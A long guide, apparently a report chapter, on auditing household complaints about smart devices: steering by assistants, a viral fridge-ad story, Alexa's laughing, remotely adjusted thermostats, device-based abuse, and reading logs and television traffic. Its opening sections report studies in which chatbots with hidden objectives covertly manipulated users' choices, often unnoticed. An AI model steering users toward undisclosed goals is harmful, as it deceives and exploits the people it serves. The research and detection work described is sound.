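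In another experiment, people who were warned about manipulation both noticed it more and resisted it more. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, a display named each manipulative tactic, highlighted the wording and explained what the chatbot stood to gain. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than the others' did, and they judged its advice to be more biased. The second result is less informative, because the display had just told them that the advice was manipulative. The amount of explanation may account for the difference from the barking dog study, but the two studies also used different tasks and measures.

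So a complaint and a changed choice are separate pieces of evidence for an auditor. A household that complains may have been steered or may have resisted, and one that starts refusing its speaker's suggestions may not know why.

### Errors of the detector and errors of the people

The software behind the barking dog also made mistakes, which are easy to confuse with the participants' own. As a check, two of the researchers read 150 of the chatbot's messages without knowing which contained planted patterns.

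| Who judged the messages | Planted patterns missed | Neutral messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two researchers | 6 of 51 (12%) | 2 of 99 (2%) |
| Detection software, average per conversation pair | 1.3 of 10 (13%) | 4.4 of 18 (25%) |
| Participants, average by group | 89% to 99% | Not reported |

The software missed few planted patterns but raised many false alarms. It had agreed with the script 92% of the time when the researchers selected it from nine candidates, but only about 80% of the time in the experiment. Some of its apparent errors may have been correct, because the chatbot chose its own wording and sometimes left out a pattern the script called for or added one where it called for none.

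The same cause doesn't explain the participants' misses. The two researchers found most of the planted patterns by reading the text, so the signs were there for people who knew what to look for. But the researchers had a codebook and no other task, while the participants were trying to plan a trip. Participants may also have noticed patterns without clicking the flag. When the researchers asked afterwards how present dark patterns had been, the average answers fell between 3.1 and 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who had noticed nothing might have answered closer to 1.

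Home complaints probably have the same problem. Someone may vaguely sense that the television keeps pushing its own films but not think it worth reporting. In the early interviews for the DISARM display, one participant described "the feeling that it was trying to push me" without knowing how. An auditor should not dismiss a complaint just because it is vague.

### Why the steering is hard to notice

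People miss steering partly because an assistant can persuade through what it leaves out. In the book experiment, two of the habits most closely linked to people choosing promoted books were adding warnings to the other books and describing them in a flat, perfunctory way. Nearly every conversation included lavish praise for promoted books, so the researchers could not tell whether the praise mattered. They did not assign these habits at random, so the links may partly reflect the kind of conversation in which the habits arose.

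A customer who is wary of a sales pitch will listen to what the assistant says about the promoted product, but the sentence that sways them may be a dull one about its rival. This would be even harder to notice on a speaker, because listeners can't look back and see that one coffee machine got four sentences and the other got one.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), by Shi, Xiao and colleagues, examined how users perceive dark patterns in chatbots. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite it for the finding that users often mistake manipulative dialogue for ordinary helpfulness, and their own results are consistent with this. People flagged flattery only 4% of the time and followed the accompanying suggestion 77% of the time. They flagged claims to human experience, such as remembering the smell of bread in Paris, 14% of the time, but still followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them.

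The tricks that are easiest to recognise may also not be the ones that work. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In some conversations they gave an AI model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics, and in others they gave it only the goal. In the conversations about public policy, a separate AI model found such tactics in 30.3% of responses when the first model had been told to use them and 8.8% when it had only the goal. On most measures, the two versions changed people's beliefs and behaviour by similar amounts.

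Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less persuasion. The model may have used guilt on people who were already refusing, so the correlation does not show that guilt backfires. But judging a device by how pushy it sounds could still mislead. An auditor who collects only conversations with obvious pressure could end up with many of the failed attempts and few of the successful ones.

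A spoken answer may influence people through the tone of voice rather than the words. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested synthetic female voices in Mandarin on 36 people, varying whether the voice sounded authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or hesitant, and how strongly. An authoritative voice raised the share of people choosing the target option from 22.7% to 77.3% when they asked factual questions, and from 2.9% to 61.7% when they shopped. The researchers report that people often did not consciously detect the manipulation.

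Of the experiments with planted steering, this one most closely resembles using a smart speaker, and its effects are very large. It needs repeating with more people before anyone relies on the size of those effects. The reported increase of more than 2,000% is so large in good part because the starting point was only 2.9%. A more urgent tone doesn't always steer people more, since exaggerated urgency could provoke resistance. If the effect holds up at even a fraction of this size, audits that use only written transcripts of what the speaker said would miss it.

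### What the experiments reveal about false alarms

Estimating the probability that a complaint of steering is correct requires a false-alarm rate as well as a hit rate, and none of these experiments provides a clean false-alarm rate. Measuring it requires a group of people whose assistant favours nothing and who answer the same questions afterwards. Werner and colleagues steered every participant towards one of two novels. Every conversation in the *AI Watchdog* experiment contained planted patterns. Google DeepMind's comparison group read information cards instead of talking to an AI, but those cards were slanted too.

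In the search condition of the book experiment, promoted books did appear first, so the 47 people (11.7%) who reported bias were right that the page favoured something. But when they named the books it had favoured, only 24.4% of their picks were correct, close to the 20% expected from guessing at random. The page also had no measurable effect on what people chose, so most of the 47 were probably reporting steering that had not happened to them.

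If about one person in nine reports bias whatever the system does, a yes alone is weak evidence of steering. Only 14.6% said yes under concealed persuasion, and the difference from search could be chance. The books people named distinguish the two conditions much better, at 68.0% correct against 24.4%. Some of that accuracy may be accidental, because so many people had chosen promoted books that those who just named their own choice would often be right. Even so, an auditor will learn more by asking "what was it pushing?" than by asking whether it pushed anything. The auditor should get the answer before showing the household any records.

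Training people to recognise manipulation does not necessarily make them raise more false alarms. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, which covered 33 experiments on misinformation. In those experiments, teaching people about common tricks helped them tell good information from bad without making them distrust everything. They mostly used fixed texts and images, and the results may differ for a talking device.

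A neutral group would also be hard to set up. Werner and colleagues point out that a model may favour products that its training text covers more than others, even without any instruction to do so. A participant who accused such an assistant of bias could be right, but the researchers would score the accusation as a false alarm.

### From paid participants to a device used for years

The exact percentages are unlikely to hold in a home. Nearly all of these people were reading text on a screen, in a single session, for a small payment. They chose books, hotels for an imaginary trip, and fictional investment funds. People recruited through research websites may also expect a trick, which would make them more alert than someone asking a speaker for a recipe.

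People at home would probably miss more steering than the participants in these experiments did. Nobody asks them afterwards whether a device seemed biased, so the spontaneous flags in the *AI Watchdog* experiment are a better guide to how often they would complain than the survey answers in the other experiments. They are also often busy with something else. And they are likely to trust an assistant that has given them correct weather forecasts for three years more than a chatbot they have used for ten minutes. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people with more trust in AI followed more of the slanted suggestions and reported less awareness of dark patterns, though the researchers measured trust only after the conversation, so it may have been partly a result of the conversation.

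Repeated use could also make steering easier to notice. People can easily overlook a brand that comes up once, but by the twentieth time someone may remark on it, and family members can compare what the speaker told each of them. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use might either strengthen the persuasion or make people sceptical of it, but they studied only a single session, so they cannot tell which.

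How strongly the device promotes an item matters at least as much. The high rates of promoted choices came from assistants instructed to persuade people. Much of the advertising on home screens is closer to the conditions that only listed promoted items first, where few people noticed anything and the effect on choices was small or absent. Applying the 61.2% figure to a row of sponsored films would therefore greatly overstate the television's effect. Nationality can also matter, since participants in India usually responded differently from those in the other two countries in the Google DeepMind studies.

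Home devices can steer people without conversation. A thermostat can change a default temperature, and a refrigerator can show an advertisement to whoever opens the door. None of these experiments measured how often people notice this kind of steering.

The finding that carries over best to home devices is that people's choices can change without their noticing, which turned up with different models, products and methods. Being happy with a choice is no evidence against steering either. A family may like its new coffee machine, and be willing to buy it again, even if the speaker steered the choice. In the book experiment, participants who had been persuaded were about as likely as everyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping theirs fell by only about five percentage points, from around 38% to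 33%.

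## Taking a complaint and reconstructing the event

An audit usually begins some days after the event, with one person's account. By then the person has often settled on a cause and told the story several times, and may have unplugged the device. The auditor has to establish what happened before asking why. This takes six steps: confirming that the event occurred and who witnessed it, recording the account, establishing when the event happened, preserving the evidence, listing everyone with access, and checking settings, enrolments and recent updates.

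Before any of the six, the auditor should talk to the complainant alone and away from the household's devices, because the cause may be someone the complainant lives with. For the same reason, *Safeguarding patients from technology-facilitated abuse in clinical settings* (Straw and Tanczer, 2023) suggests that clinicians consider removing electronic devices from the room before a sensitive consultation.

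### Confirming the event

The eight rival explanations apply only if something happened. The auditor checks whether it did by asking who was there, what each person saw or heard, and whether anyone has a photograph or recording. Nobody managed to check a story that spread in December 2025 this way.

Someone wrote on a British legal advice forum on Reddit that a smart fridge had shown their sister the words "We're sorry we upset you, Carol". The sister's name was Carol, and she had schizophrenia. According to the post, she believed someone was contacting her through the fridge, took a taxi to hospital and spent two days there under observation. TechSpot repeated the story as fact.

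The advertisement was real and promoted *Pluribus*, a series on Apple TV. AppleInsider reported that several people had seen the same words, including the name "Carol", on different devices, so nobody had chosen the name to match the owner of a particular fridge.

The hospital visit is much more doubtful. The Reddit account was new, and no outlet had managed to reach either sibling, according to The Mary Sue's *'Pluribus' messaging took a dark turn… or did it?* About three weeks before the post, someone had joked under a photograph of the advertisement, "Just imagine your name is Carol, you're in psychosis". An American man on Reddit who said he had taken the photograph thought the story had probably grown out of that comment, according to an update to Notebookcheck's *Woman with schizophrenia hospitalized after seeing an advert on Samsung smart fridge* (2025). Slavin (2025), in *Truth behind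 viral claim woman had psychotic episode*, concluded that the joke makes the story far less likely but doesn't settle the question. The story could still be true, since people do open new accounts to ask about a relative's illness and some people with schizophrenia are called Carol.

The location raises another doubt, because the poster asked about British law and Samsung's advertising pilot covered only the United States, as Rogelberg reported. But an advertisement could also reach the screen through the fridge's web browser. 9to5Google's *Samsung says its smart fridges will not display full-screen ads* reports that Samsung commented in November on a Reddit photograph of a full-screen advertisement on one of its fridges, and that the advertisement appeared to have come from a website open in the browser. The article doesn't name the advertisement, but the date and description fit the Carol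 photograph. An auditor who reached the sister would therefore want to ask whether she had been browsing the web on her fridge.

The file on this case should contain three separate findings: the advertisement existed, it did not address anyone personally, and nobody has confirmed that this woman saw it. The usual mistake at this step is to use one finding to decide another. For example, a photograph from someone else's kitchen doesn't confirm the hospital visit, and doubts about the visit don't show that the advertisement was fake. A complaint without a witness may still be true, since many people are alone when a device goes wrong.

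### Recording the account without suggesting a cause

The poster wrote that they had found the photograph on Facebook, sent it to their sister and asked whether this was what she had seen. She said it was. Even if this account is true, her answer is weak evidence, because the photograph and the question gave her the wording, the yellow background and the answer her sibling expected. An auditor would ask her to write down or sketch what she remembered before showing her the photograph, preferably among several others.

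The written record should keep the person's own words and separate what they observed from what they concluded. For example, "It named the brand when I asked about descaling" is an observation, while "It heard us at dinner" is an explanation and should be recorded under a separate heading. The auditor should let the person finish before reading out any list of possible causes. The survey by Segijn and colleagues showed that people may accept an explanation they hadn't thought of themselves, so hearing a list can change their account.

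Careful wording helps most when coincidence or heightened attention may explain the complaint. The auditor can ask what else the speaker recommended that week, and whether it had ever named the brand before the dinner. This step goes wrong when the auditor simplifies the story. In early 2018, owners of Amazon's Echo speakers began to report that Alexa was laughing at them unprompted. One owner wrote that the sound was a recording of a woman laughing, not Alexa's usual laugh, and that they had at first suspected it was being sent to the speaker from the television. A note that said only "Alexa laughed" would have left out both details.

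### Fixing the time

With an accurate time, the auditor can compare the event with command histories, software updates and company announcements, and rule out, say, an update that arrived a week later. People tend to round times, or remember when they told somebody instead of when the event happened. A message sent straight afterwards is more reliable, and several Echo owners posted on Twitter soon after the laugh. Without such a message, the auditor should write down the earliest and latest possible times. If this range covers a whole day, some command or update is likely to fall inside it by chance.

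Amazon said the laughter happened because Alexa could, in rare circumstances, mistakenly hear "Alexa, laugh". Vanian (2018) reported in *Amazon's Echo Speakers Are Spontaneously Laughing* that the company disabled that phrase and replaced it with "Alexa, can you laugh?", which is harder to mishear. It also made Alexa answer "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing, so that a listener could at least tell that the speaker had registered a request. Gurman (2018) reported in *Amazon Says It Has Fixed Randomly Laughing Alexa Speakers* that Amazon had deployed the fix by the end of 7 March, the day it acknowledged the problem.

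This explanation fits some reports better than others. NPR (2018) quoted a user whose lights kept coming back on. After the third request to turn them off, Alexa stopped responding and gave what the user called an "evil laugh". A misheard command is easy to believe here because someone had just been talking to the speaker, though the laugh must have felt like mockery. Other owners said that nobody had spoken, that nobody was in the room, or that the app showed no command. One, quoted in Language Log's *Alexa laughs*, had not heard the chime that normally follows an accidental activation. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon confirms Alexa is randomly laughing at Echo users* (2018) pointed out that Amazon did not explain these cases or how the mishearing happened.

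A voice on a television might have triggered some of the laughs. To check this for a single household, the auditor would compare the time of the laugh with the speaker's command history in the next stage of the audit. If the laughter stopped after the fix on 7 March, that alone would not show that mishearing was the cause, because it could also have stopped by chance. The owner who described the recorded laugh had heard it twice in about two months. If laughs came at random once a month on average, more than a third of months would have none even without a fix.

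Malfunction is still the best explanation of the laughter as a whole. Nothing in the reports suggests that Amazon or anyone else wanted it to happen, and by the owners' own accounts, the only thing it led them to do was unplug their speakers.

### Preserving evidence before a reset

One Echo owner wrote that her household had just unplugged every speaker in the house. This is understandable, but it prevents anyone from observing a repeat. A factory reset is worse, because it can erase the settings and account links that would explain the event. Even if the reset ends the problem, it reveals little about the cause, since it may clear a fault, a forgotten setting and another person's access all at once.

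Before changing anything, the auditor should photograph the screen, the settings and the software version, save notifications and emails, and note which accounts the device uses. Support instructions can lead the auditor to change the device too early. Samsung's *How to turn off ads on a Family Hub smart fridge* tells owners who can't find the advertising setting to check for a software update first. That is sensible advice for someone who wants the advertisements gone, but installing the update changes the software the auditor is trying to examine.

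Preserving records lets the auditor later distinguish between malfunction, forgotten settings and other people's access, though it doesn't rule out any of them by itself. It can also backfire badly if another person controls the account, because a request to download its history may trigger an email alerting that person.

### Listing everyone with access

The list of who may have access to the device should include everyone who lives in the home, former residents, guests who connected a phone, whoever installed the device, and relatives who have the app. It should also include companies, such as the manufacturer, the energy supplier and the firm that fitted the alarm. For each, the auditor records what they can change, whether they can change it remotely, and whether anyone ever removed their access.

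This is the step that tests whether another person caused the event. Its main weakness is that the complainant may not know who has access, and will probably think of people before companies. During a hot week in Texas in June 2021, some parents seem to have blamed their children for turning up the thermostat. FOX 4's *Some smart thermostats adjusted remotely during ERCOT's call for conservation* assured them that the children had been telling the truth. (ERCOT is the organisation that runs most of the state's electricity grid.)

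### Checking settings, enrolments and updates

On Wednesday 16 June, Brandon English came home from work to a hot house in Deer Park, near Houston. His wife and daughters, one of them three months old, had woken from a nap sweating, with the temperature at 78°F (about 26°C). Nobody at home had touched the thermostat. Soon afterwards his wife got an alert on her phone, and the family learned that someone had raised the temperature remotely for a three-hour "energy saving event", as KSDK's *'Woke up sweating'* reported.

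EnergyHub, which runs a programme called Smart Savers Texas, adjusted the thermostats, though ERCOT was an obvious suspect because it had been asking Texans all week to use less electricity. Gizmodo's *Texas Power Companies Are Remotely Raising Temperatures on Residents' Smart Thermostats* reports that the local utility, CenterPoint Energy, said it had held a "test curtailment event" that Wednesday from 2 to 5 p.m. and had notified EnergyHub, which then adjusted participating customers' thermostats. The programme can raise a thermostat by up to four degrees Fahrenheit (just over two degrees Celsius). It is an example of demand response, in which companies reduce customers' electricity use when supply is short.

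English said his wife had turned the temperature back down at 2:30, which was during the test event. But the event had begun only half an hour earlier, and half an hour is rather quick for a house to warm up, so an auditor would still want the thermostat's own temperature record.

Customers consented by accepting the terms of a sweepstakes, which let EnergyHub adjust their thermostats in exchange for a chance to win up to $5,000 towards their energy bills. The television host Tucker Carlson said that power companies were raising temperatures without people's permission. Mulder (2021), in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*, rated the claim false, but found it unclear why the English family didn't know they were enrolled. Their thermostat had come with a home security package, and EnergyHub had partnerships with security dealers.

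EnergyHub told Mulder that customers join through an app, agree to the terms and then receive two emails, one confirming the application and one with the decision. An auditor could check when those emails were sent and to whose address. The auditor might find that English had forgotten signing up, that his wife had done it, or that an installer had used some other address. Each finding would lead to a different conclusion about consent, even though the temperature rose in the same way.

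The family's complaint was therefore correct about what happened. An outside party changed the temperature of their home for its own purpose, which was to relieve the grid and had nothing to do with them in particular. The enrolment rules out a malfunction, but it doesn't establish that the family knew what they had agreed to. It would take a trial to find out whether such events change how much electricity people use overall.

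The date of the event also needs to be compared with the dates of updates. Samsung told Android Authority that the update bringing advertisements to its fridges would come with terms of service and a privacy notice. A disclosed feature is the likely explanation if an owner first saw an advertisement the morning after that update, but not if the advertisement appeared a month before it.

The most common mistake at this last step is probably to stop looking after finding an enrolment. An enrolment explains only events within its terms. According to FOX 4, Smart Savers Texas made its adjustments between 1 June and 30 September, on non-holiday weekdays from 1 p.m. to 7 p.m., for one to four hours at a time. If the heating in an enrolled house goes off at 2 a.m. in January, something else caused it.

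### When someone in the household is the cause

Sometimes the cause is a partner or former partner. For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (2023), Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues interviewed 17 people who support victims of abuse and three who had themselves been abused through connected devices. The interviewees described 39 cases, including spying with hidden GPS trackers and harassment with thermostats and light bulbs. According to the interviews, this abuse is hard to prove because devices rarely give any sign of misuse. The researchers looked for people who had encountered it, so the study can't show how common it is.

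The abuser often needs no technical skill. Stephenson and colleagues cite earlier research showing that whoever installs a home device has the most control over it and may deliberately restrict what others can do with it. *Abuse Vectors*, by Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, sorts abuse through devices into four patterns: covert spying, unauthorised access, repurposing and intended use. Because a device can be used abusively as intended, an auditor can't clear a partner by finding that the thermostat works properly and that every change came from an authorised account.

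Abuse also undermines the first step of the procedure. Researchers have found that abusers use home devices and then deny what happened, to make victims doubt their own perceptions. A partner who says "nothing was wrong with the heating, she imagines things" may be the cause of the complaint rather than an independent witness. In that case, the complainant may say that the thermostat is punishing them when someone is deliberately using it to do so.

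Dismissing such a complaint is more dangerous than investigating a thermostat that turns out to be faulty, which takes only an afternoon. Dismissal can leave a person living with someone who controls the heating, the cameras or the door locks, and it can discourage them from asking again. Victims avoid formal help partly because they fear not being believed, according to *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026). But a false accusation also does harm, so taking the complaint seriously doesn't justify naming a culprit early.

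The usual remedies, such as changing a password, removing someone's access or resetting a device, may alert the abuser, destroy evidence or provoke retaliation. Tabassum and colleagues drew 2,797 questions from posts on a Reddit forum about stalking and examined the answers people would find online. In the sample they checked by hand, 17.3% of web pages, 13.3% of Reddit threads and 19.6% of chatbot responses contained damaging guidance. Much of the rest may have been sound, but neither someone in danger nor an auditor with no training in abuse can easily tell the difference.

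If the access list or the complainant's account points to a partner, the auditor should stop before making any visible change and help the person contact a domestic abuse service, using a phone and an account that the partner can't reach. The person needs both the auditor and the service, because Stephenson and colleagues found that these services often lack training in connected devices. Their interviews also suggest that ending this kind of abuse is nearly impossible while the victim still lives with the abuser, so a technical fix may have to wait until there is a plan to leave safely.

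Health services are not well prepared either. Straw and Tanczer reviewed 59 articles and found only one that dealt with protecting patients in clinical settings from abuse through technology, and it was about nurses and teenagers' sexting. They recommend that psychiatrists include a digital history in their assessments, and that doctors learn to recognise injuries from heat, light or noise that someone else controls.

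### When a complaint may involve psychosis

Some people who complain about a device are experiencing psychosis, and their delusions often involve devices. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of patients at one American outpatient programme between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 who had delusions, 104 had delusions about technology, and the odds of having them rose by about 15% a year. The patients were already in treatment for psychosis, so the figures don't show how many complaints about home devices come from delusions.

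An auditor can't recognise a delusion by how strange the story sounds. Ordinary events such as a router resetting or an app's logo changing set off fears of persecution in some of these patients, so a delusional account can include real events. A man in Texas who said that a company he had never heard of was heating his house remotely might have sounded unwell, but he could have been right.

Bokhari and colleagues advise clinicians to weigh a belief's plausibility less than how firmly the person holds it, how much it preoccupies and distresses them, and how far it disrupts their life. They warn that clinicians who don't understand the technology may treat a legitimate worry as illness or dismiss something that needs care. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* likewise places fears about technology on a continuum from realistic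 privacy concerns to paranoia, and stresses the need to ask patients explicitly about their devices.

None of this equips an auditor to make a diagnosis, but they can accurately report what the device did, for example that the router restarted at ten past three after an automatic update. It is best to say this plainly, without endorsing or disputing the person's belief that someone is persecuting them. If the person is very distressed, is no longer eating or sleeping, or talks about harming themselves or anyone else, urgent medical help comes before the audit.

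A diagnosis doesn't show whether the complaint is true either. People with schizophrenia also own faulty speakers and see odd advertisements, and some have abusive partners who may take advantage of the fact that nobody believes them. The same six steps therefore apply. With the complainant's permission, the auditor can pass the findings to their clinician. Passing them through a relative is riskier, at least until the auditor knows who controls the devices.

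Testing the belief with the person can help. Bokhari and colleagues describe how a clinician and a patient used the internet to test a delusion about the internet, and the results counted against it. This was a single case during therapy, and repeated checking and asking for reassurance can help keep such beliefs going. An auditor should therefore involve the person's clinician, and agree with the person beforehand on one test and what each result would mean. Recording the home's network traffic needs particular care, because a person who already feels watched may see the recording equipment as more surveillance.

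## Reading device logs, account records and network traffic

After establishing when an event happened and preserving the evidence, the auditor looks for telemetry, the records of what the device sensed, sent, received and did. Telemetry comes from the activity history in the device's app, from the company's files through a legal access request, and from network traffic that the auditor captures at the router. The company under suspicion controls the app history and the files, so captured traffic is the only record that doesn't depend on the company.

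### Activity history in the app

The activity history is the quickest record to get. Amazon's Alexa app lists past requests with a transcript, and plays back the audio if the account saves recordings. Google offers a similar history through the account linked to a speaker, including speakers that run Gemini for Home, its successor to Google Assistant. The auditor opens the history with the account holder and photographs every entry from a few hours before the event to a few hours after. The auditor then gives the device a new command to check whether the history records it at the right time. This is free and takes perhaps an hour.

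A device's history is good evidence that a request reached the device, but much weaker evidence that nothing else happened. Anyone with the account password can usually delete entries, and an automatic deletion setting may have removed them. A list of requests may also leave out what the device offered unprompted, such as an advertisement.

On a television, the auditor usually has to start with the setting for automatic content recognition (ACR). Many smart televisions have ACR, which samples the picture or sound, turns the sample into a code called a fingerprint, and matches it against a library to identify the programme. *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026) summarises the answers, which The Verge published in November 2026. Côté tested 15 devices for the review site RTINGS and noted most brands' names for the setting in *Testing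 Smart TV Tracking* (2026).

| Television | Name of the setting | Maker's answer on the default |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Viewing Information Services | Off |
| LG | Viewing Information Agreement | Off |
| Roku | Smart TV Experience | Off in the United States |
| Amazon Fire TV | Device Usage Data; Collect App and Over-The-Air Data | Off |
| TCL | Interactive Service | User chooses at setup |
| Sony | Samba Interactive TV | No answer |
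| Vizio | Viewing Data | No answer |
| Hisense (VIDAA) | Enhanced Viewing Service | No answer |

The answers don't always match what buyers find. In July, Côté found both Amazon settings on by default. Amazon may have changed them by November, or may not count them as ACR. On the Hisense set, ACR also appeared as a picture mode that promised better image and sound, so someone could have turned it on without thinking about tracking. The auditor should photograph the setting on the household's own television. The photo will show whether recognition is on, but not which programmes the maker has recorded.

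### Legal access requests

Someone in the household can ask a company for what it has recorded. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The copy is normally free and due within a month, or three months for complex requests. California gives its residents a similar right, with a 45-day limit that companies can extend to 90 days.

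To request records, the account holder writes to the company's privacy team, proves their identity, and gives the device's serial number and the period in question. It helps to ask specifically for recordings and transcripts from that period, the origin of each command, any advertising categories the company has assigned to the household, and the names of companies that received the data. If several companies can control the device, each needs its own request. The English family in Texas would probably have learned more from EnergyHub, which raised the temperature, than from their thermostat's maker.

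For a television, the request should also include the set's advertising ID. In *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024) found that logging in or out of an account made no real difference to ACR traffic on Samsung and LG televisions. They suspect the makers identify viewers by the advertising ID or the home's internet address. If so, a search for the customer's email address could find nothing even though the company has months of viewing records.

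The household should make the request before switching ACR off. Samsung told The Verge that it deletes the ACR data it has collected when a customer opts out, so a household that opts out first may lose the data it wants to see. But under Roku's policy, the company keeps what it collected while the feature was on and may still share it.

A company's reply to a customer's data request can prove that it held a recording, a viewing record or an advertising label. An empty reply proves much less, because the company searches its own files and decides what belongs to the customer. It may also have deleted the data, passed it to another firm, or withheld parts that concern other people in the home.

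### Capturing traffic at the router

An auditor captures traffic by routing the device through equipment that copies everything it sends and receives. Côté used a network switch that duplicated each device's traffic for Wireshark, a free program for recording and inspecting it. Anselmi and colleagues set up a small server as the television's Wi-Fi access point. A suitable switch costs a few tens of pounds, but learning to read the results can take days.

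The auditor starts recording network traffic before switching the device on, because in its first few seconds a device looks up most of the servers it will use. The auditor then uses the device in one way for a fixed time, such as an hour, changes one thing and repeats the recording. The recording should cover only that device, because the rest of the household's browsing is private. It can't recover past events, so unless the router was already keeping records, the auditor has to wait for an event to happen again or try to recreate it.

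Home devices encrypt nearly all their traffic, so the auditor usually cannot read what they send. But encryption leaves three things visible:

- **Destination.** The device usually looks up a server by name, and a name such as samsungacr.com suggests its purpose.
- **Timing.** A burst of data just after someone speaks means something different from one that comes every 15 seconds all day.
- **Volume.** Even heavily compressed speech takes up about a kilobyte per second, so a speaker that streamed a two-hour dinner would send roughly seven megabytes.

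If the speaker sent only a few hundred kilobytes during dinner, it didn't stream audio of the whole conversation. It could still have sent a transcript, since two hours of talk takes up only about 100 kilobytes as text. A total of a few kilobytes rules out a transcript that evening too, though the device could have stored the material to send later.

A network capture cannot show what a device stores while it is offline, because the device sends no traffic then. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work* reported that a Portuguese consumer group wanted the courts to examine LG televisions, partly because of tests involving audio storage while the sets were offline. LG denies the spying allegation.

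### The 2024 audit of Samsung and LG televisions

Anselmi and colleagues used destination, timing and volume to study ACR without decrypting anything. They tested one Samsung and one LG television in the United Kingdom and did the same in the United States. Scripts switched each set on, used it for an hour and switched it off again, in six scenarios:

- leaving it on the home page;
- watching a broadcast channel through the antenna;
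- streaming one of the manufacturer's own free channels;
- streaming Netflix or YouTube;
- using it as a screen for a laptop or games console connected by HDMI cable;
- mirroring YouTube from a phone or laptop.

The researchers ran every scenario logged in and logged out, and with tracking allowed and refused. They kept only traffic with servers that had "acr" in their names. No official document describes what those servers do, but tracking blocklists included them, and the TVs contacted them at regular intervals, which they did not do with ordinary advertising servers.

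The LG set sent data every 15 seconds. According to LG's documentation, it makes a capture every 10 milliseconds, so each burst could cover up to 1,500 captures. The Samsung set sent data every minute, with larger peaks about every five minutes. Samsung's documented rate is one capture every half second, so a minute's burst would cover 120 captures. Anselmi and colleagues infer that both televisions collect fingerprints and send them in batches.

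In the United Kingdom, traffic was heaviest when the sets showed antenna television or HDMI input. A television used only as a laptop screen could therefore still have been sending fingerprints of whatever was on the laptop. In the other scenarios, the peaks were up to 12 times smaller. During Netflix, the sets still contacted ACR servers but sent so little data that it probably didn't include fingerprints. In the United States, the manufacturers' own channels produced about as much traffic as broadcast television, perhaps because of different agreements with the channels' owners.

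After the researchers opted out, the televisions in both countries stopped contacting the ACR servers. This is strong evidence that the controls worked on those sets. It doesn't show which control was responsible, because the researchers changed every advertising and tracking option together, including six on the Samsung. They also looked only for servers with "acr" in the name, so they could have missed fingerprints sent to other servers.

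### Later television audits

Côté got partly similar results in 2026. On a Samsung, an LG and a Sony, the regular bursts stopped or changed dramatically after opting out. On the other televisions, including a TCL, Côté couldn't separate ACR from the rest of the traffic, so turning ACR off produced no clear change. The setting may or may not have worked on the TCL. An auditor who gets this result should report it as inconclusive.

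The LG in Côté's tests sent regular bursts on the home screen, in Netflix and while playing a video from a USB drive. It sent much more with a games console or laptop connected by HDMI. Côté's graph for the Samsung also shows bursts during Netflix, but they went to log-ingestion.samsungacr.com, a server that Anselmi and colleagues thought received routine logs, with fingerprints going elsewhere. The graph is good evidence that the setting changed something, but not that Samsung was identifying what people watched on Netflix.

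*Watching the Watchers* (Mammadov, Joshi and colleagues, 2027), a forthcoming conference paper, describes a larger study with a less reassuring result. The researchers ran 5,943 automated experiments at Northeastern University on 12 televisions from ten manufacturers, across ten viewing scenarios. They played the same content on every set and looked for servers whose traffic responded to it. This method can also find ACR servers whose names don't reveal their purpose.

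According to The Verge's account of the study, most of the sets stopped sending data to the suspected ACR servers after the researchers opted out, but the Samsung, Roku and Vizio sets did not. The Samsung set sent less data. On Roku's system, ACR still applied to the company's own channel. Opting out made no difference on the Vizio set, and a Vizio spokesperson said the traffic was routine data such as diagnostics. The researchers could not disprove this because the traffic was encrypted.

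The three audits had conflicting results for Samsung. They tested different models at different times and used different criteria for which servers to count, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. A household can't rely on any of the audits to answer the question for its own television, but it can repeat the comparison with the setting on and off.

Northeastern's researchers were once able to read the data itself, because a flaw in VIDAA, the system on Hisense, Toshiba and some other televisions, let them receive ACR results from other people's sets. They collected data from more than a million sets in three hours. Each message contained an audio fingerprint, the input in use and an identifier that the owner cannot reset. VIDAA has since added a login requirement. The messages confirm that VIDAA sets send viewing data out of the home, so nobody has to infer it from the timing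 and volume of traffic.

### Speakers that wake by accident

A smart speaker checks for its wake word on the device itself and sends audio to the company when it detects the word. If it mistakes other sounds for the wake word, it can send a few seconds of private conversation. People who suspect that their speaker listened to them are then right that it recorded them, even if nobody intended it to.

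*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) measured how often smart speakers wake by mistake. The researchers played speech and other audio to the speakers in sets of about 24 hours, each played twice. They watched each speaker's light to see when it woke, and checked whether anyone in the audio had said the wake word or a related word. Results differed a good deal among the Amazon Echo's four wake words.

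| Echo wake word | Accidental activations |
|---|---|
| Alexa | 99 |
| Computer | 77 |
| Amazon | 57 |
| Echo | 43 |

These totals cover the whole test, so they allow a comparison between wake words but don't give an hourly rate for a kitchen. "Alexa" woke the speaker by mistake more than twice as often as "Echo", so changing the wake word is an easy thing to try. Audio without speech seemed less likely to wake the speakers.

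Some activations end quickly because the company's servers check the wake word again and reject it. The researchers assumed that if the light stayed on for at least two seconds, both the speaker and the servers had wrongly detected the wake word. People usually say about five words in two seconds, which is enough to mention a coffee brand. But a shorter flash doesn't prove that no audio left the house, because the servers need audio to check.

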